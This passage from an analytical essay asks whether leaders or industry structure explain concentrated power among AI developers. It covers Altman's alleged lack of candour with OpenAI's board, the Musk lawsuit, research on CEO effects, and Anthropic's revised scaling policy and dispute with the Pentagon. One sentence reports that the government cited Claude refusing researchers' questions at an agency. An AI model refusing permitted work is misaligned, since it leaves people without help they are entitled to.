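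### What the board knew

OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss Altman at any time, but it needed accurate information to judge whether it should, and much of its information came from Altman. Helen Toner, a director from 2021 to 2023, said that for years he had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information and misrepresenting events (Fortune, 2024).

The best-attested example concerns safety reviews. Courthouse News reports that Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman once told the board that OpenAI's deployment safety board had tested and reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when it had done so for only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4, only one of which had been approved by a safety committee that OpenAI shared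 with Microsoft. In Farrow's version, Toner asked for the paperwork and found that nobody had approved the most controversial features.

The accounts disagree about the product and the committee but agree on the central point. They don't count as three independent confirmations, because Toner discovered the discrepancy and the other accounts may all go back to her. However, McCauley gave hers under oath, and the committee's records should show what it had approved. A false statement like this would matter more than a boast about table tennis, because a board that believes someone has checked a model has no reason to delay its release.

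The wider case rests on two sets of documents. International Business Times' *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) reports that Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman in autumn 2023, using Slack messages and personnel files. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had earlier filled more than 200 pages with notes, according to Tech Brew. Farrow and Marantz describe an accumulation of small incidents that persuaded Sutskever and others that Altman shouldn't be in charge of such a powerful technology. They found no single decisive act in either set of documents.

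Nobody seriously disputes that Sutskever and Amodei wrote these complaints down, or that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". Their accounts of the incidents, and the claim that Altman meant to mislead people, remain allegations. He disputes several of the events and says he doesn't recall others.

The reporters also say that some staff were alarmed when people at the highest levels of OpenAI discussed selling AGI to the highest international bidder and playing the United States, China and Russia against each other. OpenAI replies that this was one of many ideas and that the company dropped it. A dropped idea can't have concentrated power, but the episode suggests how few people would have been involved in the decision if the company had gone ahead.

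A former OpenAI researcher told The New Yorker that Altman tended to set up governance structures that looked constraining on paper and later manoeuvred around them. This is probably the most important claim in the case for individual causes, because it would explain how one man could run a company whose non-profit board had every formal power over him. The obvious example is the board's dismissal of Altman, after which he was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. But part-time directors everywhere depend on executives for information, and they often lose fights with a successful chief executive. Altman may have been unusually skilled at using a weakness that most boards share.

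### What the verdict left open

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit mission. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

Altman's honesty became one of the main subjects of the OpenAI trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She also said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was honest, he said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. Asked whether people he had done business with had repeatedly called him a liar, he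 said he had heard people say that. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes Altman as meek on the stand.

The trial also reflected badly on Musk. Engadget calls him combative and testy, and says he was away during closing arguments although the judge had ordered him to stay available. Altman testified that Musk had damaged morale at OpenAI by insisting on ranking researchers by their accomplishments and cutting many of them. OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout that he was trying to sabotage a competitor.

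On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, because any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates for his claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their founding promises, let alone whether Altman or Musk was fit to control advanced AI.

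Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. That summer, xAI was also pursuing an appeal there in a separate case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. The lower court has dismissed that case twice.

Each side in the lawsuit explained OpenAI's transformation in a way that suited it. Musk blamed the character of Altman and Brockman. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said in its defence that the company had to become more commercial because advanced AI takes billions of dollars in computing resources, which is again the argument from fixed costs.

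One strong point in favour of OpenAI's version is that Musk himself accepted it when he proposed a for-profit company or a merger with Tesla. But while the cost of compute can explain why OpenAI needed investors, it can't explain what its directors heard about a safety review.

### Where the reporters put the blame

Critics of Altman often cite Farrow and the journalist Karen Hao, but neither blames him alone. In Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, Farrow said the main thing that happened in November 2023 was that "capitalism prevailed". Directors who cared about safety faced opposition from investors and employees with a great deal of money at stake. The directors also followed legal advice not to explain themselves, which some of them now think was bad advice. Farrow added that economic incentives were outpacing oversight across the industry.

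Farrow's view of Altman's motives is milder than that of many of his sources, some of whom used words such as "sociopath". He sees Altman as a people pleaser, not especially Machiavellian, who works out what the person across the table wants and tells them that he wants it too. One former director thought that Altman believes his own sales pitches while he is making them. If so, he isn't following a plan to gain control, but the effect on a board could be much the same, because a false account misinforms directors whether or not he believes it.

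Murati told OpenAI staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button", according to Fortune (2025), which draws on an article Hao wrote for The Atlantic. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) also describes criticism of Altman by Dario and Daniela Amodei.

The book's main argument is about a system, though. Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took resources that weren't theirs, relied on cheap labour and justified this as progress. In her telling, Altman helped build OpenAI into such a company and harmed the people around him. But the comparison also covers his competitors, and would still apply to OpenAI if he left.

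Altman's supporters also rely on an individual explanation. According to Tom's Guide's summary of the New Yorker article, *'Almost a sociopathic lack of concern'*, some of his colleagues credit him with OpenAI's rapid growth and influence. His supporters and critics disagree about whether he has been good for the company or the world, but both assume that OpenAI would have been much less powerful without him. Neither group has much reason to question this assumption, because it makes their story about him more important.

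Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told AP that the trial showed how much the future of AI depends on a very small group of people and their personal rivalries. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thought AI would probably keep advancing even if OpenAI didn't. Both could be right, because a rivalry can decide which company leads without much affecting how fast the technology improves.

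### Altman and the ring of power

Altman gave his own account in a post on 10 April 2026, hours after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house and a few days after the New Yorker article appeared. He called the article "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes much of the post.

Altman admitted to many mistakes. He wrote that being conflict-averse had caused great pain for him and for OpenAI, and that he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the board. He didn't say that he had lied to it. He was proud of refusing Musk the "unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI" and presented that refusal as one of the reasons the company still existed.

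In the post, Altman also offered a theory of why people in AI behave as they do. He compared the industry's conflicts to the "ring of power", the magic ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts anyone who holds it. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), he meant that people who have seen AGI coming can't stop trying to control it. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", which meant giving individuals more power and keeping democratic institutions in charge. He added that OpenAI should have a voice, but not all the power.

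On this theory, it matters little who leads a developer, because the prospect of controlling AGI would affect Altman, Musk or anybody else in the same way. That is close to a structural explanation. Yet Altman describes his resistance to Musk as a personal choice that changed the outcome. If he could resist Musk's bid for control, it is harder to argue that nobody could resist the temptation to make one.

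Altman's conduct fits the post in one important respect, since he runs OpenAI without voting control. The lobbying and the October 2022 email are harder to reconcile with it. When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* for his personal reason for starting OpenAI, he said that building AGI and making it a force for good would be one of the most interesting and positive things anyone could do. A person can sincerely believe that and also want to be the one who does it.

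### Witnesses with something to gain

Almost everyone who has testified about Altman has a stake in what people think of him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei later founded competing companies. Musk owns another. Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman and then lost their seats when he returned, so they have a decision to defend. Many of his defenders work for him or have money in OpenAI. The same caution applies to what Altman and Brockman say about Musk, whose lawsuit threatened their jobs.

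Farrow told WNYC Studios that some of Altman's rivals were circulating lurid claims about his private life, in some cases through intermediaries whom Musk had paid. He and Marantz spent months investigating the most persistent claim and found nothing to support it. Farrow did not treat the complaints about Altman's honesty as part of the same campaign. He thought the false claims had obscured the better-founded criticism.

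Some of the evidence is more trustworthy because of when it was written. Amodei kept his notes while he worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever wrote his memos months before he left, so neither man was yet competing with the company. Their complaints are also similar, though they wrote about three years apart. However, both men had already fallen out with Altman, and Sutskever was collecting material to persuade the board to dismiss him, so he had no reason to include examples of Altman telling the truth.

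Hindsight is a separate problem, even when witnesses are honest. Suppose that 1,000 founders start companies, that half of them are unusually persuasive, and that one in 100 succeeds purely by luck. About ten will succeed, and about five of those will be persuasive. A reporter who profiles those five will find persuasion at every turning point, such as winning the first investor, hiring a star recruit and surviving a boardroom crisis. Persuasion will look like the cause of their success, although the 500 unpersuasive founders succeeded at the same rate. The New Yorker reporting has the same limitation. Interviews with 100 people who know Altman can show a good deal about how he behaves, but they contain no information about equally persuasive founders who failed.

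This is less of a problem for the 2017 emails, because the founders wrote them before anyone knew that OpenAI would succeed. The emails show people choosing between arrangements for control with some idea of what was at stake, so they support the individual explanation better than most stories about Altman's character, even though they are mainly about Musk.

The evidence also fits the concentration of power within firms much better than its concentration among a few firms. If Altman kept information from his directors, he gained freedom inside OpenAI, but he didn't make it harder to start a competitor. He may even have made new competitors more likely. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all distrusted him and left to start their own AI companies, and Musk founded xAI after losing a fight for control of OpenAI. If OpenAI's early leaders had trusted one another more, several of its competitors might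 never have existed.

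## What studies of leaders find about when individuals matter

The best evidence from studies of leaders suggests that they matter most when they face few constraints. Nobody can rerun OpenAI's history with a different founder, so researchers have looked for cases where a leader was replaced almost by chance, or where the same manager worked for several companies, and measured what changed. They studied countries and ordinary companies, so their results apply to AI developers only by analogy.

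### When a national leader dies in office

Comparing a country's growth before and after a change of leader usually proves little about the leader's effect, because a recession can itself bring down a government. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so it is almost random. The data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, Jones and Olken excluded 28 who were assassinated, since a failing economy can motivate an assassination. They also dropped cases with gaps in the growth data or deaths too close together, which left 57.

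For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they also needed to know how much it normally changed in the same countries. The variance of the changes, which measures how widely they are spread, was 31% higher around leaders' deaths than at other times. They could then estimate how much leaders differ:

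effect of leader quality = √(extra variance × variance of yearly growth ÷ years in each period)

Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so its variance was 36. A leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five leaders in six, therefore raises growth by √(0.31 × 36 ÷ 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger. When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes in growth.

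Economic growth didn't rise or fall on average after a leader's death. Some countries did better under the next leader and others did worse. China, one of the more dramatic cases, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after him.

Jones and Olken found that leaders affected economic growth in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. They found no clear effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for those with no political parties or legislature to contest their rule. They concluded that Weber was about right that individuals could shape events when institutions were too weak to stop them.

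The difference between autocracies and democracies might also arise because democracies keep choosing similar leaders, not only because they restrain them. Jones and Olken point out that their test finds no effect when successive leaders are very alike, even if each has a great deal of influence. Autocrats who had seized power seemed to matter somewhat more than those who had come to power in other ways, which hints that selection plays a part, but the samples were too small to separate the effects of selection and restraint.

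If companies work like countries, leaders should matter most at developers where one person controls the votes, such as SpaceX and Meta. However, a chief executive with every vote still has to keep customers and researchers, who can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a dictatorship. The study also can't identify which leaders mattered. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, makes this criticism, noting that an effect across all leaders is weak evidence about any particular one.

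### Managers who change companies

Researchers can study more leaders in business, but fewer who were replaced by chance. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 top managers across about 600 large American companies to see whether managers' habits moved with them. Each manager had worked for at least two of the companies. If a company bought more rivals than usual while a certain manager was there, and the manager's next company then did the same, the manager was a plausible cause.

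One study found that managers' identities explained, on average, more than 4 additional percentage points of the variation in company policies, after accounting for lasting differences between companies, the year, and changes in factors such as size and profit. For acquisitions, the figure was about 11 points. Managers in the top quarter raised a company's return on assets by about 3 percentage points, while those in the bottom quarter lowered it by about the same amount.

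As Bertrand and Schoar said, this doesn't prove that the managers caused the changes, because companies don't hire managers at random. A board that has already decided to buy its rivals will look for a manager who has done so before. Bertrand and Schoar found almost no sign of the new manager's habits in the three years before that manager arrived, so the changes weren't already under way. But a board could have chosen the policy and waited for the right person to carry it out.

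In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied chief executives who left for outside reasons, to try to exclude departures timed by the board. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but changed an unusual amount after others, particularly when the company had many candidates to choose from. A new chief executive may therefore make a big difference mainly when the board wants change, in which case much of the credit belongs to the board.

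The statistics are also in some doubt. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and mostly got weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, the imaginary careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones. This is a reason to worry about relying on the original figures, but it isn't decisive, because Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, showed with simulated data that this test can miss real effects when few managers change companies.

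### How much of a company's performance is luck

A third method estimates how much of the variation in company performance is explained by who was in charge. Researchers take many years of profits from many companies and first work out how much of the variation goes with the year, the industry and the company. They call the additional share explained by the chief executive the CEO effect. Most estimates have been near 15% of the total variation.

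Markus Fitza, a management professor, objected in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that chance alone would produce such an effect. Suppose that a company's yearly results are pure noise, with variance σ², and that each chief executive serves T years. Good and bad years won't cancel out exactly in so short a time, so some executives will have better averages than others. The variance of those averages is

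σ² ÷ T

With four-year terms, this is a quarter of the total. A researcher who credits executives with their average results would conclude that they explain 25% of performance, even though they had no influence.

Fitza tested how much of the CEO effect could be chance by replacing real profits with random numbers. Fitza found a CEO effect of 17.7% in the real data and 13.3% in the random data, and concluded that only 3.9% to 5% clearly exceeded chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) describe this result and repeat the test in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*.

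The numbers of executives, companies and yearly results determine how large a CEO effect should appear by chance. Quigley and Graffin had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. Once each company has its own average, only the differences between executives at the same company remain, so random numbers should give a CEO effect of about (3,627 − 1,399) ÷ 20,348, or 10.9%. They got 11% from random numbers, so Fitza was right that the usual method counts luck as part of the CEO effect.

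He subtracts too much, however. Noise makes up all of the variation in random data but only about half of the variation in real profits, so the false effect in the real data should be only about half as large. Quigley and Graffin corrected for the false effect with adjusted R², which penalises a model for each extra quantity it estimates, and with a multilevel model, which tests whether executives' averages differ by more than noise would make them.

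| Method | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted R² | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. His first simulation drew a new random number every year, but luck can last for an executive's whole term. For example, a new chief executive may inherit a successful product or a lawsuit from the last one.

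Quigley and Graffin concede that they can't rule this out. They expect such luck to cancel out across many executives, since it makes some ordinary ones look exceptional and some exceptional ones look ordinary. It would cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures how much executives differ. If luck is unrelated to skill, its variance adds to that of skill, so lasting luck inflates the estimated CEO effect. The true figure is probably above Fitza's 5% and below 21.8%, but these studies can't narrow it much further.

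A more recent method compares real changes of leader with invented ones. In *CEOs and Firm Performance*, Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025) used records of every Hungarian company from 1992 to 2022 and assigned fake changes to companies that had kept the same chief executive. After allowing for the differences that also appeared in the fake cases, they found that a better chief executive raised performance by 3% and a worse one lowered it by 2%. Their model treats strategic decisions as the owners' and only operations as the chief executive's. Musk and Zuckerberg make both kinds of decision, so the figures may understate what a controlling founder can do.

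None of this research measures concentration across an industry. A chief executive who takes customers from a rival can have a large effect on both companies without changing concentration at all. If two companies split a market 60 to 40 and then swap places, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 5,200 before and after. The studies that divide differences in company performance among causes also remove whatever all companies in a year or industry have in common before estimating the effect of individual leaders. If one leader's product launch made every developer spend more on compute, that influence would mostly count as an effect of the year or the industry. The size of the CEO effect therefore wouldn't establish how much influence leaders have had on the structure of the AI industry.

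### Screened and unscreened leaders

How much a leader matters may also depend on how they got the job. Gautam Mukunda makes this argument in his book *Indispensable*, which Whitford and Elkind (2012) reviewed for Fortune in *Does experience really count for leaders?* He calls the screening of future leaders "leader filtration". In a tight process, such as promotion through the military or General Electric, people who know the candidates well reject the unusual ones over many years. The remaining candidates are so similar that "removing any single candidate would have little impact". A loose process lets some unusual people through, and they tend to be either great successes or great failures.

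A leader's death in office might make little difference in some countries because the next leader has passed the same screening. The two may be nearly interchangeable, even if the office is powerful.

Mukunda tested the theory on American presidents. He classed them as filtered if they had spent eight years in national elective politics before taking office and unfiltered if they had not, then combined several rankings of their performance. Seven of the top ten were unfiltered, including Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and so were eight of the bottom ten, including Harding and Andrew Johnson. This supports the theory only if unfiltered presidents are clearly rarer in the middle of the ranking. Whitford and Elkind also doubt that everyone would accept the ranking, and they question some of Mukunda's history.

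On this theory, founders of AI companies should be extreme leaders. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng each founded or co-founded the company he runs, so no organisation promoted them step by step to the top. Whitford and Elkind cite venture capitalists' vetting of entrepreneurs as an example of a loose process. Sundar Pichai, by contrast, worked at Google for more than a decade before becoming its chief executive. The theory predicts that replacing Pichai with another senior Google executive would change less than replacing Musk with another founder.

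The fit is doubtful, partly because few of these men were unknown when they gained power over AI. Musk had run Tesla and SpaceX for well over a decade before he founded xAI, and Altman had led Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor. Investors could judge both on long records, even if no employer had screened them. Venture capitalists may also prefer founders who are confident, ambitious and impatient with rules. If so, the founders who succeed would resemble each other even though the selection process is loose, and another founder in Musk's place might have asked for much the same control.

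Competition also screens out some founders. Most who make terrible business decisions lose their companies before they have much influence on anyone else, so fewer commercial failures will reach the frontier than the theory predicts. But competition tests whether founders can raise money and sell products, not how they would use power that nobody can take away. A board could test this, but it can do little when the founder controls the votes.

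### Ambition or luck

Any screening starts with the people who put themselves forward, and they may not be the best ones. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025) ran a large laboratory experiment that randomly assigned managers to several teams and adjusted for team members' skill to estimate how much each manager added. Managers made a large difference, but people who wanted to be in charge did worse than managers chosen at random. Skill at making economic decisions was a much better predictor of how well a manager would do.

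Companies that gave power to whoever wanted it most would therefore get worse managers than they could have had. The same study suggests that companies usually choose better than that, since participants who managed well in the laboratory were also more likely to be promoted in their real jobs. But founders don't need anyone's permission to take charge, so ambition probably matters more in starting a company than in rising through one. Laboratory teams are also very different from a trillion-dollar company, and wanting to lead may be an advantage when the task is persuading investors.

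Amodei has put more weight on luck. On a podcast in February 2026, he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that "there's a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) also reports him saying that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power had concentrated, and that it had happened almost by accident. He has an interest in this account because nobody is to blame for an accident, though it is less flattering than saying that the best people had won.

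If only very ambitious people start AI companies, the winners would all be ambitious even if chance determined which companies succeeded. This makes the individual explanation partly structural, because different luck would have produced different leaders who were similarly ambitious.

Chance may explain which start-ups grew into frontier developers, but it is a much weaker explanation for how these leaders keep their power, because Musk and Anthropic's founders chose the voting terms that protect them.

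## Whether different leaders would have changed the outcome

Two episodes come close to showing what a different leader would have done at a frontier developer, which studies of other companies can't show. OpenAI's board replaced Altman for five days in November 2023, and Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, has had different leaders from OpenAI's. Anyone who knows the outcome can make either the structural or the individual explanation fit it, so it is fairer to state what each predicts first.

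### Five days at OpenAI

If money determined the outcome at OpenAI, we would expect the investors and employees with the most to lose to have led the resistance to the board, and to have accepted any chief executive who protected the business. If Altman's network and skill determined it, we would expect them to have insisted on him even when another capable candidate was available.

The board had a strong legal position because it ran the non-profit that governed all of OpenAI's activities, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. OpenAI (2023) stated that most directors were independent and that these directors held no equity. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Removing Altman took four votes, so without Brockman, Sutskever and all three outsiders had to agree.

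The directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, some weeks after Sutskever had compiled his memos. In their announcement, they accused him of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to keep his job. He resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

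On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors began talks with him that failed on Sunday. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. Press reports said the board had also approached Dario Amodei about taking over OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic, and that he declined.

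On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replaced the other directors. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm's review found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

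Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter. OpenAI had been arranging for the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and others to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation earlier that year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Microsoft's offer also supports the structural explanation. Without it, 700 people would have been threatening to leave and look for separate jobs. Microsoft had the compute and rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt a large part of the company. The directors gave in, though nobody had outvoted them, because the organisation they controlled was about to lose almost all its staff.

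Murati's role is the best evidence for the individual explanation. She knew the products, already had the job and might have been able to save the share sale, yet she worked for Altman's return. The Friday resignations also came before Microsoft's offer. Altman also had an unusual network. He ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and helped companies such as Airbnb and Stripe grow, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son Sam Altman y Greg Brockman, fundadores y creadores de ChatGPT* (2026). Even Shear had been in Y Combinator's first group of founders.

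The directors' choices also mattered. They gave the staff little explanation, surprised their main investor and did not have a successor who would stand by the decision. A better-prepared board might have held out, since employees who doubted Altman had been given no reason to accept losing money.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang, by comparison, was a founder without his investors' support. He had led the company since 1993. *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* (Bell, 2026) reported his departure on 12 November 2026, during a scandal over personal relationships. International Business Times Australia's *Why Did Jensen Huang Resign So Fast?* notes that he owned about 3.5% of Nvidia and had no shares with extra votes, and that a majority of the 11 directors could remove him. Those directors had expressed confidence in him four days before the announcement. Nvidia then lost about $600 billion in market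 value in a week, and he resigned, though the company has not said why.

Altman and Huang were both founders whom a board could legally remove, and in both cases the outcome matched what investors wanted. Two cases with such different causes are weak evidence, but they suggest that a founder's reputation protects him only while investors think they need him. At OpenAI, capital and equity gave the board's opponents the leverage to win, and they used it to bring Altman back because of his standing.

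Sam Altman's return to OpenAI probably didn't make the industry more concentrated. The directors' attempt to check his power could have left one fewer independent frontier developer if most of the staff had followed him to Microsoft, or if OpenAI had merged with Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's founders built

Anthropic was founded in reaction to OpenAI. If structure matters most, it should have ended up raising similar sums, selling similar products and giving up promises that its rivals didn't match. It should have stayed different, even where that was expensive, if leaders matter most.

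WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried it was not on a path to develop AI safely. At first they did act differently. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race, as TIME reported in a 2024 profile. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Anthropic released Claude a few months later, so holding Claude back had delayed Anthropic's own product without preventing the race.

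Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have become much more alike. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, including the private sale to other technology companies. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives its revenue for the first nine months of the year as $33.24 billion and its spending on infrastructure and computing power as about $14 billion. A company that large needs chips, investors and paying customers as much as OpenAI does.

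Different leaders produced more concentrated formal control within Anthropic than within OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10% of its shares but just over half of the votes on general matters, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Altman has no voting control at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders may want the votes to protect the company's safety mission from shareholders, but the votes also protect the founders themselves from shareholders.

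### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clearer test, because in it Anthropic promised to accept a disadvantage that competitors might not. The 2023 policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. It also committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

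Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argued that some of its promises made sense only if other companies matched them, and that falling behind would itself be bad for safety. The company turned some safeguards, including a demanding security standard from the research organisation RAND, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

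Critics saw Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic who defends the change, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it couldn't later back out. A critic who replied to the post on the forum LessWrong blamed Anthropic for that impression, because its employees had described the policy to him in those terms more than a dozen times. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider safety commitments from any developer worthless.

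The structural explanation predicted the change to Anthropic's pledge, and the company's stated reasons closely match the textbook description of a collective-action problem. The written exception weakens the accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't support the individual explanation, because if the pledge bound Anthropic only while others made similar pledges, it depended on what competitors did from the beginning.

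Despite competition, Anthropic's leaders could have kept the pledge and accepted a smaller role if it forced them to stop. They rejected this because they believed AI would be less safe without Anthropic at the frontier. People with less confidence in their own importance might have decided otherwise, but they probably wouldn't run a frontier developer for long, because a company that stops falls behind.

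Later in 2026, Anthropic also delayed training its next model, though no pledge required it to. Dropping its earlier pledge therefore gave its leaders more discretion but didn't end their willingness to pause.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic chose differently that same February, when it refused US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's demand that it drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic did accept some military work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that the military already had Claude in classified systems and had reportedly used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

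On 3 March the Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it keep contractors from using Claude in defence work. Anthropic challenged both designations. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that a California judge called one "unlawful retaliation". A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other a month later. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently.

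| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction blocks the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

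The D.C. Circuit decided that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company spoke publicly about AI safety. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

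The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case anyway, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, as the government was breaking with Anthropic. Altman said it contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. Critics replied that it allowed any lawful use, which gives less protection than a ban if the law permits some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. Within days Altman conceded that the timing had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added clearer wording on domestic surveillance. Both companies wanted business from the same government, so their different conduct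 is good evidence that leaders matter.

Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, an estimate no court has confirmed. But its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and investors still bought its shares. This may explain why it held its position on permitted uses in the same month that it dropped the pledge to pause. Losing defence contracts was expensive, but a long pause could have left Anthropic behind the frontier. Competition made some principles much harder to keep than others, and the leaders decided which ones to keep.

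The refusal limited the Pentagon's use of Claude but had much less effect on its use of AI overall, because OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon. The same refusal would have mattered far more if there had been only one frontier developer. The character of the people who run AI developers therefore matters more when there are fewer developers.

### Meta and open weights

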